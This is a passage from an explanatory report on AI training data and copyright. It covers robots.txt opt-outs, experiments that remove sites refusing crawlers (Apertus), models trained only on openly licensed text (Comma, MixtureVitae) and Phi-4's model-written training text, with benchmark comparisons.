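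After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on newspapers in the base corpus that the library had thought it was free to share. The researchers removed about a billion words and trained new models, which performed about as well, even though newspapers as a whole had been the most useful addition.

### Can developers license text at web scale?

Developers reply that dealing with a library or publisher is the easy case. Anthropic told Judge Alsup that negotiating licences would cost more than the books were worth to it, so it would either stop dealing with rights holders or stop developing the technology. Alsup thought the evidence could support either side. OpenAI makes a similar argument about negotiating for any single work.

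Chhabria was much less sympathetic. He called the idea that requiring licences would halt the development of language models "nonsense", given the revenue that companies expect from them. Meta had forecast between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. He expected publishers to acquire the necessary rights from authors and sell access to many books at once, particularly if developers had no free alternative. He wrote that if developers chose public-domain books over paying, that would suggest they didn't need the copyrighted ones so badly.

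His argument is convincing for books, which have identifiable authors and publishers who already deal in rights, but weaker for the open web. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive covers 33.1 million domains, averaging 65 pages each. At 1,750 tokens a page, an agreement with the average site's owner would cover about 113,000 tokens, less than one novel, and filtering would remove most of them. If each agreement took only $100 of staff time, agreements covering every domain would cost $3.3 billion before any fees. Many sites, such as forums, also publish text whose copyright belongs to their users.

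A developer could license only the largest sites and archives, but it would lose much of the variety that makes the web useful. Small websites, such as gardening forums, aren't sold in second-hand copies, so a developer can't buy them as Anthropic bought books. For these sites, the realistic choices are to use the text without an individual agreement, rely on an open licence if there is one, or leave it out.

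## The Swiss experiments on leaving out sites that refuse crawlers

Many site owners have asked AI developers not to train on their pages. Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich, two Swiss universities, have tested what a developer loses by honoring these requests. They first trained small models with and without those sites, then built Apertus, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their work is the most direct evidence on the third claim, that training needs text whose owners have opted out.

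### What a robots.txt file can do

Crawlers are supposed to read a site's robots.txt, a short public file, before they copy anything. This one asks OpenAI's crawler to keep off the whole site and every other crawler to skip one folder:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The convention dates from the 1990s, and all the major search engines follow it. But *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) points out that it isn't legally enforceable. Opt-outs can have more legal force in the European Union, whose copyright directive requires owners to express them in machine-readable form. IPTC, a standards body for news publishers, now recommends thirteen techniques for doing this, according to its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

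The file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, received a $5,000 bandwidth bill after one AI company's crawler downloaded 73 terabytes, according to *Web Data Diminishes*. Some sites have therefore started blocking crawlers at the server. Cloudflare, a web-security company, now blocks crawlers from a list of AI companies by default and offers a tool that feeds crawlers machine-written decoy pages.

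Sites that refuse crawlers can still end up in training data even when crawlers obey robots.txt, because a refusal applies only to the crawlers it names and only from the day the owner adds it. A newspaper that refuses GPTBot but forgets CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, will still end up in an archive that OpenAI can download. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the sites behind an image-text dataset made from Common Crawl and found rules for CCBot in 353,000 of their robots.txt files. Common Crawl respects such rules, so many owners probably added refusals after it had copied their pages.

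### How refusals spread

Refusals rose sharply from mid-2023, when OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google gave sites a way to refuse AI training without disappearing from its search results. Longpre and colleagues traced the change through archived robots.txt files from about 14,000 web domains that were sources for three public training corpora. They counted a domain's text as restricted if the domain completely refused at least one crawler from a group of AI developers and web archives.

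| Share of text restricted by robots.txt | About a year earlier | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text in the three corpora | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Text from the largest sources | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest sources | 3% | nearly 45% |

Some developers faced far more refusals than others. Of the text from one corpus's largest sources, 25.9% came from sites that refused OpenAI, 13.3% from sites that refused Anthropic and 4.1% from sites that refused Meta. If each developer obeyed only the rules addressed to its own crawler, OpenAI would lose about six times as much of this text as Meta.

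The robots.txt figures probably understate how many owners object. Longpre and colleagues also examined terms of service, which restricted crawling for about 45% of the text in the same corpus. Crawlers mostly ignore such terms, and the Swiss experiments don't apply them either.

Recent estimates of how many sites refuse AI crawlers vary widely. HasData, a company that sells scraping tools, found that 10.3% of the 10,000 most popular sites and 56.4% of news publishers refuse at least one AI crawler. Thunderbit, using the same list of popular sites in 2026, found that 20.3% refuse. It counted only the 7,248 sites whose files it could read, but dividing by all 10,000 would still give 14.7%. The scraping company Zyte found an even higher share, nearly 40% of top sites, in a survey reported by Andrews in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*.

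Smaller sites refuse less often. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, found that 5.89% of about 140 million websites block GPTBot. Some rules that name an AI crawler admit it. TechnologyChecker reports that a Cloudflare snapshot of 4,242 robots.txt files from 28 September 2026 contained 1.6 rules refusing GPTBot for every rule admitting it. All of these figures count sites and don't show how much usable text the refusals cover, which matters more for training.

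### Training with and without the refusing sites

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the "data compliance gap", the difference in test results between two models that differ only in whether their developers removed sites that refuse AI crawlers from the training data. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl, and checked each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. They removed the pages of sites that refused the AI crawlers on their list, including pages that Common Crawl had copied years before the refusal.

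This removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly in news, science and health. The remaining corpus had a slightly smaller share of news and science and a slightly larger share of personal blogs, but its mix of topics was otherwise much the same.

The team then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version, using 100 billion tokens for each. The two models scored almost the same on ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The one trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the one trained without the refusing sites averaged 42.8%.

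That small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The model trained on everything scored 52.2% and the other scored 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Without WinoGrande, the model trained on everything leads by 0.3 points. Both models also scored about 20% on a commonsense test with five possible answers, which is no better than guessing. Models this small can barely do these tests, so their scores can't show much of a gap.

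Fan and colleagues next simulated every news publisher refusing crawlers. They removed 1,158 news sites from the already reduced corpus, which cut about another 4% of its tokens, and trained a third model. They report that it averaged 42.6%. It also did no worse on political claims or on facts that change over time, where news articles should help most.

The model trained without the refusing sites was, however, worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables and lists are common on the science and medical sites that refuse crawlers, and that newspaper articles help a model reject false claims. These gaps were smaller after much longer training.

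### Adding the refused pages back

A developer might also train mainly on permitted text and add, near the end, text from sites that refuse crawlers, perhaps after paying for it. To test this, Fan and colleagues took models trained without those sites and continued training them, either on more permitted text or on a mixture that included refused pages from one field. They ran the test twice, with totals of 100 billion and 1.7 trillion tokens.

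| Field of the added pages, and test | 100 billion tokens: without → with | 1.7 trillion tokens: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| News: questions on Reuters articles | 52.9 → 52.5 | 65.1 → 64.6 |
| News: facts that change over time | 53.0 → 54.2 | 52.8 → 54.1 |
| Medicine: questions on biomedical research | 57.4 → 57.0 | 61.4 → 63.0 |
| Medicine: public-health and scientific claims | 41.5 → 42.1 | 44.5 → 46.9 |
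| Maths and science: science exam questions | 88.4 → 89.0 | 90.0 → 90.0 |

Fan and colleagues consider medicine the only field with a consistent benefit, and that benefit is clear only in the longer training run. News pages raised one score by more than a point in both runs, but medical pages raised the same score just as much in the shorter run, so the gain from news pages may be due to chance.

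The medical sites that refused crawlers also held more text, about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for news sites and 1.4 billion for maths and science sites. The result may therefore reflect how much medical text was missing as well as how hard it was to replace.

Some of that text is available from other sources. One of the medical sites that refuse crawlers belongs to BioMed Central, which publishes research articles under an open licence, so anyone may share them elsewhere.

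### Why the gap was so small

Removing a site from the training data can leave copies of its text on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched for runs of 50 words that also appeared on the New York Times site. They found them in 0.354% of documents in the full corpus and 0.267% after removing sites that refused crawlers, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained. One match was a Times article about a Google and NASA laboratory, republished on a personal website that didn't refuse crawlers.

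Some matches are not leaked copies, because the refusing site was never the only source of the text. For example, some pages shared a passage with Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, because both quoted "The Raven". Medical Xpress, a news site that refuses crawlers, had republished a Stanford press release that other sites also carried.

These copies weaken the opt-out, because the Times can close its own site to crawlers but can't edit the robots.txt of every blog that has pasted in its articles. They also weaken the experiment, because leaving out certain web addresses, as Fan and colleagues did, has a smaller effect than leaving out everything the owners of those addresses wrote. A stricter test would also remove the copies, and might find a larger gap.

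The copies didn't fully make up for the missing sites. Given the opening of a Times article, the model trained without the refusing sites reproduced slightly less of what followed than the other model did. It also answered 27.5% of 1,000 factual questions about the articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the other model, but this 14-question difference could easily be chance.

Small sites probably help too. A local paper and a specialist blog may report the same event as the Times, and a model can learn the fact from either. This works only while enough of these sites allow crawlers. The simulation covered news publishers, so it doesn't show what would happen if the blogs, forums and small organisations that fill the gaps also refused.

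Old archives also make refusals look less harmful to models than they may become. A developer can draw on years of copies, summaries and discussions of an event from 2015, but for an event next month it may have only the sites that still admit crawlers then. Refusals therefore matter more for keeping models up to date than for teaching them general knowledge, which partly supports the claim that training needs newly collected text. Developers can supply some recent facts, though, by letting a model look them up instead of training on them.

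The experiment also didn't test a shortage of text, because both models trained on 100 billion tokens even though one corpus was smaller. Each run took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, a forty-thousandth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3 model. Larger models retain more of their training text, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap would grow with model size.

### Apertus

The Swiss teams applied the same policy at a much larger scale in Apertus, which they released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English.

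The team ranked web domains by how much text they supplied, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. They downloaded each site's robots.txt in January 2025 and applied it to everything Common Crawl had collected since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. They treated a missing file as permission, so they kept the text of owners who had never heard of robots.txt or whose sites had gone offline.

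The 15 trillion tokens show that respecting these refusals still left enough text to match the amount Meta used for Llama 3. That makes the Llama models of the same size a useful comparison. These are scores for base models, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | Average of six language-understanding tests | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8 billion | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 65.4 | 63.4 |
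| Apertus | 70 billion | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 69.8 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus model roughly matches its Llama counterpart. The larger one keeps up on language understanding but scores more than 10 points lower on MMLU. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised Llama's MMLU score by 12.5 points and Apertus's by only 3.6.

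This could mean that missing text hurts large models more, as Fan and colleagues thought possible, but there are other explanations. The Apertus team had no time to work out the best learning rate for each size, and they spent much of their training on languages that MMLU doesn't test. They also used a training method that skips some tokens to discourage memorisation. OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3 whose developers also publish their training data, scored higher on MMLU than the larger Apertus model with fewer than half the parameters, so the training recipe matters a lot. Separating these causes would require training a second Apertus in the same way with the refusing sites included, which would be very expensive.

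Apertus also depends indirectly on models whose training data is secret. During post-training, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to grade answers on controversial topics and a grader adapted from a Llama model to grade the rest. The opt-outs applied to Apertus's training text did not cover the text used to train these graders.

The teams released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). They continued training the original models, adding 4 trillion tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger, including images and audio. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that results improved on nearly every test, with opt-outs still applied to old crawls. The smaller model followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including some with undisclosed training data. Letting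 it reason before answering raised its mathematics scores by up to 20 points, so missing web pages did not cause all of its weakness in mathematics.

Neither version is a frontier model. Xu, Turki and colleagues acknowledge that models with fully public training data still trail other freely downloadable ones. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The closest evidence from a frontier model comes from GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI says it took steps to apply opt-outs where signals were available. Even with those steps, the training data could include a good deal of text from sites that now refuse crawlers.

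## Comma and other models trained on openly licensed text

Apertus's developers removed sites that refuse crawlers, but they kept much text that nobody had licensed for reuse. Other researchers have trained models only on text that anyone may copy, change and share, which directly tests the claim that training needs unlicensed text. The best known of these are the two Comma models, released in June 2025. Both score slightly higher on average than Meta's 2023 Llama models of the same size and training length, but only because they are better at writing code. A later comparison that varied only the training corpus found that training on Comma's text gave clearly worse results.

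### Eight terabytes from 30 sources

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the corpus behind Comma, which holds 8 terabytes of text, including computer code, patents, research papers, court decisions, old books and Wikipedia. The team accepted works that were in the public domain or under licences that allow any use, such as the Creative Commons licence CC BY, which requires only credit. They rejected works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation.

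Checking licences took a lot of manual work. People often repost copyrighted material under an open licence they have no right to grant, which researchers call licence laundering. The team therefore left out YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts, and picked about 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. They also ignored the open licences attached to web corpora such as FineWeb, because those licences do not cover the pages themselves.

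For web pages, the team searched 52 Common Crawl archives for mentions of a suitable Creative Commons licence, then checked the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text. Only 537 passed. A licence notice may, for example, cover only a photograph or one part of a site. The search missed many sites that show their licence as an image, so the web has more openly licensed text than the team found. The team ended up with 260 gigabytes, or about 65 billion tokens, which is about 0.05% of what Villalobos and colleagues estimate Common Crawl holds.

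The rest came mostly from bulk downloads, archives and public databases. Much of this still counts as scraping, so the Common Pile tests only whether developers need unlicensed text. About half of the dataset's text dates from 2020 or later, so openly licensed text includes far more than the century-old works that OpenAI described to the House of Lords.

Filtering reduced the corpus from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, or about 460 billion tokens. Code shrank the most because the team kept only well-documented, educational files in common programming languages. The table shows some of the main sources and how often the shorter of Comma's two main training runs used each one.

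| Source | Gigabytes before filtering | After filtering | Passes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 4,775 | 260 | 2 | 13% |
| US patents | 1,003 | 661 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 260 | 58 | 6 | 9% |
| Research papers in many fields | 188 | 183 | 6 | 27% |
| Biomedical papers | 159 | 147 | 1 | 4% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 104 | 90 | 6 | 13% |
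| Wikipedia and related sites | 91 | 57 | 6 | 9% |
| US books from before 1929 | 74 | 46 | 1 | 1% |

To choose these proportions, Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of the larger sources and compared the results. A source's size was a poor predictor of its quality. Patents make up more than a third of the filtered corpus, but the team used only a quarter of them. Nearly three-quarters of the training tokens came from sources that the model was trained on six times. Only about 315 billion of the trillion training tokens were unique.

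For the longer run, the team used the same mixture twice, which meant up to 16 passes over some sources. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 16 passes are worth only about 10.5 times as much as one. Kandpal and colleagues expect a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would do better.

### Comma against Llama

The two Comma models each have 7 billion parameters. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, so they can be compared with similar models trained on unlicensed text. Kandpal and colleagues tested them on nine sets of questions about knowledge and reasoning and two sets of programming problems. The table gives scores in per cent. The averages that exclude programming are calculated from the published results.

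| Model | Training tokens | All 11 tests | Without programming | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 |
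| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 |

Comma's average score across all the tests is higher than both Llama models', but it falls below both when the programming tests are left out. DeepSeek LLM, a newer model with the same training budget, scores higher than Comma on both averages. Comma does well on MMLU's exam questions, which is consistent with the large number of research papers in its training data.

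Comma's worst results are on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA, which tests reasoning about practical physical tasks. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little of this material because the people who write it seldom add an open licence.

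More training on the same text would probably not fix this. Doubling Comma's training raised its HellaSwag score by only 1.8 points. Qwen3, a much stronger model that Kandpal and colleagues included to show current practice, scores less than a point above Llama 1 on HellaSwag, even though it was trained on 36 times as many tokens. Llama 1's advantage on HellaSwag seems to come from the kind of text it was trained on.

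Kandpal and colleagues also trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on several corpora, using 28 billion tokens each. The model trained on the Common Pile's filtered mixture averaged 40.8%, while those trained on three earlier openly licensed corpora averaged between 36.2% and 37.6%. The model trained on OSCAR, a lightly filtered web corpus, averaged 40.9%, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus, averaged 43.7%.

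EleutherAI helped build the corpus, and its blog post *The Common Pile v0.1* says "the common idea that unlicensed text drives performance is unjustified". It attributes FineWeb's lead to a much larger starting pool, which let FineWeb's makers keep only the best pages. This is plausible, since Kandpal and colleagues set a very low quality threshold for their own web pages. The disadvantage remains, though, because most of the web has no open licence, and a developer who rules out unlicensed text has far fewer good pages to choose from. EleutherAI expects the gap to narrow as people publish more openly licensed text.

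### Nine corpora and one recipe

Comma and Llama differ in training text, settings and software, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences in *open-sci-ref-0.02* by training the same models on nine corpora. They trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each time. Six of the corpora have mixed or unspecified licences. The other three are Comma's training mixture, the English part of a multilingual collection called Common Corpus, and MixtureVitae, which combines openly licensed text with other material.

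Models trained on Comma's mixture or Common Corpus did worse at every size than models trained on any of the six mixed-licence corpora. At 1.7 billion parameters, models trained on the mixed-licence corpora averaged between 0.54 and 0.64 on eleven tests, where 1 is a perfect score. The model trained on Comma's mixture averaged 0.50, and the one trained on Common Corpus averaged 0.47. Common Corpus stayed last and Comma's mixture second to last when any one test was left out.

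These results differ from those of Kandpal and colleagues on one point. In their smaller experiment, Comma's mixture beat the Pile, an older mixed-licence corpus, but here the Pile won by 0.04. The later experiment trained models for more than ten times as long and used a somewhat different set of tests. Either difference could explain the reversal.

The comparison may disadvantage Comma's mixture in two ways. To keep the comparison equal, Nezhurina and colleagues tuned their training settings on two web corpora and used them unchanged for everything else, but those settings may suit web text better. The eleven tests also include no programming, where Comma is strongest. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, a model trained on Comma's mixture with the same recipe solved 22%, while models trained on most of the web corpora solved almost none. Still, Comma's mixture has a large and consistent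 disadvantage in everyday knowledge and general language understanding.

### Why MixtureVitae did better

MixtureVitae ranked eighth of the nine corpora with the smallest model and fourth with the largest. At the largest size, its average score was almost the same as FineWeb-Edu's, but models trained on the two corpora did well on different tests.

| Corpus, with 1.7 billion parameters | All 11 tests | MMLU | CommonSenseQA | Average of the other nine |
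|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| MixtureVitae | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Comma's mixture | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Common Corpus, English | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

MMLU offers four answers and CommonSenseQA five, so random guessing would score about 0.25 and 0.20. Every model in the table except MixtureVitae's scores close to that on both. Nezhurina and colleagues think these tests are especially sensitive to whether a model has seen instructions and worked reasoning in training. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu has a clear lead, and without CommonSenseQA, MixtureVitae drops from fourth place to seventh.

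The 211-billion-token corpus in *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) includes encyclopedias, papers, code and web pages. It also includes many mathematics problems with solutions, programming exercises, and instructions with answers, much of it written by models. Developers often save such text for later stages of training, but Nguyen and colleagues mixed it in from the start. They also rewrote an existing collection of tasks as multiple-choice questions, which may have taught the model how to answer tests like MMLU.

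To measure the effect of this material, the team trained models on 100 billion tokens with and without it, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained on the full mixture solved 47% of the problems. The model trained without the web pages solved 41%, and the one trained without the instruction, reasoning and mathematics material solved 3%. Removing either also lowered the average on general tests, but removing the web pages lowered it less.

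After 300 billion tokens, MixtureVitae's model solved 53% of GSM8K, compared with 6% for Comma's mixture and 2% or 3% for the web corpora. It also beat SmolLM2, a model of the same size trained on 11 trillion tokens, which solved 31%. The score held up when Nguyen and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped with the training text. But MixtureVitae contains GSM8K's official practice problems, so its model, unlike most of the others, had trained on this kind of question. Nguyen and colleagues don't list CommonSenseQA, the test that helps MixtureVitae most in the later comparison, in their overlap check.

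Nguyen and colleagues conclude that capable models can be trained without indiscriminately scraping copyrighted text. They also reported that MixtureVitae overtook FineWeb-Edu on ten tests that did not include CommonSenseQA. In the scores that Nezhurina and colleagues published for the same tests, FineWeb-Edu is ahead, 0.60 to 0.57. Several people worked on both papers, and the later one concludes more cautiously that a corpus's licences alone don't predict how well a model will perform. The mixture of material, the filtering and the choice of tests also matter.

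### "Risk-mitigated" sources

Some of the text in MixtureVitae is not openly licensed. About 11 billion tokens, or 5%, come from government websites outside the US federal government, whose text may be under copyright. Nguyen and colleagues call such sources "risk-mitigated". They rely on US fair use and on the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, and argue that governments publish these pages to inform the public and are unlikely to lose sales. They removed pages with phrases such as "All Rights Reserved". OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on fair use, but for books and news articles that their owners sell.

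Another 26.6 billion tokens are code from The Stack, whose makers checked the licence of each project but not of every file in it. The web text comes from existing collections of crawled pages, including Nemotron-CC. The team kept pages from government sites, pages from about 50 other sites whose terms two of the researchers had examined, and pages that mentioned an open licence.

The last of these filters is the weakest. When Kandpal and colleagues checked domains they had found by a similar search, almost half failed. MixtureVitae also uses YouTube Commons, which Kandpal and colleagues rejected because they did not trust its licences. Nguyen and colleagues don't promise that MixtureVitae is free of legal risk, and they advise users to consult a lawyer.

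A corpus can also be called "open" simply because anyone may download it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained mostly on data from public collections, many of them derived from web crawls. Its developers say that only one corpus, which they licensed commercially and cannot republish, keeps the model from meeting a stricter standard for open data.

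### Does model-written text inherit scraping?

Nguyen and colleagues accepted model-written text only if the starting material was openly licensed or in the public domain and the model that wrote it had a permissive licence. But a model's licence covers only how people may use the model, so developers can grant a permissive one even after training on scraped books and websites. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) notes that almost all downloadable language models have trained on sources with mixed licences. MixtureVitae's model therefore probably learned some of its mathematics indirectly from text that its developers had tried to avoid.

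MixtureVitae is good evidence that a developer can now train a small model that is good at mathematics without collecting unlicensed text for the purpose. But it is much weaker evidence that such a model could exist if nobody had ever trained on unlicensed text. CommonCanvas's machine-written captions had the same problem.

Kandpal and colleagues left out model-written text because it's unclear whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can be openly licensed. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, describes similar problems. The model's developers had used a Tamil translation of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers produced with a commercial model. The translation's stated licence allows commercial use, but the original's does not. They had also used a program that turns scanned pages into text, and its licence treats any model trained substantially on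 the program's output as a derivative. They hold that a model is not a copy or adaptation of its training data, but acknowledge that the law is unsettled.

Some synthetic text avoids the problem entirely. Nguyen and colleagues wrote scripts that generate arithmetic and algebra problems with step-by-step solutions from templates, without a language model. For less predictable material, a developer could use a model trained only on openly licensed text. However, Comma's mixture scored 6% on GSM8K, which suggests it would be a poor source of synthetic mathematics text.

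### What a larger test would need

Training these models took very little computing power by current standards. Comma's longer run took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. In the nine-corpus comparison, the largest models trained on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a twentieth of Comma's longer run.

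Models trained on openly licensed text have also been used to reduce how much copyrighted text other models reproduce. For this purpose, He and colleagues trained TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion parameters, on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. They run it alongside a larger model trained on mixed-licence text and limit how far the larger model's word choices can differ from TinyComma's. They regard models like TinyComma as legally safer but less capable.

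To test openly licensed text fairly, researchers would need to train two much larger models with the same recipe, one on openly licensed text and the other on a mixed-licence corpus. Both corpora would need similar amounts of code, mathematics and instructions. Otherwise, as with MixtureVitae, nobody could tell whether the licences or the mix of content had caused a difference in results. Any model-written text would have to come from models trained only on openly licensed text. The researchers would also need to tune the settings equally well for both corpora and repeat the test at several model sizes, because MixtureVitae's rank changed so much between 130 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest longer training runs and a wider range of tests as next steps.

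The Common Pile already has enough text for a useful version of this experiment. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 trillion tokens, which is about three passes over the filtered corpus. Training it would take about seven times as much computing power as Comma's longer run. However, more than a third of the text would be patents unless the researchers used fewer of them and repeated the better sources more often.

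Matching the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 would be much harder, because it would take about 33 passes over the Common Pile. Those passes would be worth only about 6.5 trillion fresh tokens under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. Common Corpus has about 2 trillion more openly licensed tokens in many languages, and *The German Commons* (2025) adds 154 billion in German. But even with the Common Pile's unfiltered text, the three collections hold only about 4 trillion tokens, less than half of what OpenAI reports using for GPT-6 Astra.

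## Phi-4 and training on text written by models

A developer who runs short of good text can have a model write more. Microsoft did this for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024 and described in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). Other models wrote more than half of its training text. On science and mathematics tests, it beat GPT-4o, the larger OpenAI model that Microsoft calls Phi-4's teacher, but it was far worse at recalling facts.

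### From seed passages to exercises

Microsoft had tried the idea before on a smaller scale. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes Phi-1.5, which Microsoft trained mostly on about 20 billion tokens of textbook-style text that a model wrote on 20,000 chosen topics.

Abdin and colleagues created about 50 types of synthetic text for Phi-4, starting mostly from passages in web pages, books and code. They picked pages with educational value, split them into passages, and scored each passage for its factual and reasoning content. A model then turned the best passages into exercises, discussions or reasoning problems, and critiqued and revised its own output.

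One seed was a scientific passage about stress and DNA methylation, the chemical marks that affect how genes work. The model first wrote a multiple-choice question about what such studies had found. It then wrote a critique saying that the question needed no outside knowledge and that the wrong answers weren't misleading enough. It brought the stress hormone cortisol into the next version, but its critique described the question as still too easy for advanced undergraduates. To make dialogues, the model presented the content of a passage in an opening turn, then wrote alternating turns and considered after each one how to make the discussion more demanding.

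The researchers also collected questions from websites and forums. They had a model answer each question several times, and dropped the question as too easy if all the answers agreed, or as too hard or unclear if none did. Questions written by people were substantially more useful for training than synthetic ones.

Abdin and colleagues suggest that model-written text is easier to learn from because a model produces each token from the ones before it. A person may write the answer to a mathematics problem before the working, so a model trained on that text has to predict the answer before it has seen any reasoning. Worked solutions written by a model have fewer such jumps.

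| Source of Phi-4's text | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text other than direct rewrites | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, some of it synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Model-written text other than code made up 55% of Phi-4's 10 trillion training tokens but only about 18% of the unique ones. In smaller trials, 12 passes over the synthetic text gave better MMLU scores than 4 passes plus new web pages.

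### Better at mathematics, worse at facts

| Test | Phi-3 (14 billion parameters) | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH, competition problems | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 77.9 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| IFEval, following detailed instructions | 57.9 | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 also did well on American school mathematics contests held in November 2024, after Microsoft had finished collecting its data, so leaked test questions don't explain its mathematics scores. Synthetic pretraining text doesn't explain all of the model's improvement, because its GPQA score rose from 47.3 to 56.1 in the later stages of post-training.

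The SimpleQA score exaggerates the weakness, because Microsoft trained Phi-4 to admit when it didn't know an answer and the scoring gives little credit for that. Abdin and colleagues got better evidence by training two 13-billion-parameter models, one only on synthetic text and the other on equal parts synthetic text and rewritten web pages. The models scored 12 and 13 points higher than Phi-3 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. But on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the first scored 14.8 points lower than Phi-3 and the second 7.7 points lower. The second probably lost less because rewritten pages still contain the facts in the originals.

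For the final model, the researchers rejected a mixture with more synthetic text because it scored 3 points lower on TriviaQA, even though it scored 0.8 points higher on average. They kept web pages mainly for the facts they contain.

### Rewriting a page and generating a chapter

Phi-4's developers used two methods to generate training text with models. A model either rewrote an existing document in another style or wrote something new from what it had learned in its own training, using the document only as a suggestion for the topic.

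*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote a web shop's page as a short Wikipedia-style article. The page sells a Porsche intercooler, a part that cools the air entering a turbocharged engine. It repeats the product's name and lists selling points in fragments, such as "Bolts in stock location with minor modifications." The article gives the same facts in complete sentences: twice the cooling area of the original part, cooler air, more power and a choice of two finishes.

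The model also rewrote the page as questions and answers, but it wrongly answered a question about the stock unit's cooling area with "100% more cooling area than the stock unit".

To generate new text, Kang and colleagues had the model outline a ten-chapter textbook on the subject of a page, then write each chapter from the outline alone. For the Porsche page, a chapter might include a passage like this invented one:

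> A turbocharger compresses air, which heats it. Hot air is less dense, so each litre carries less oxygen for burning fuel. Exercise: an intercooler cools air from 120 °C to 60 °C at constant pressure. How much denser does the air become? Answer: density is inversely proportional to absolute temperature, so it rises by a factor of 393/333, or about 18%.

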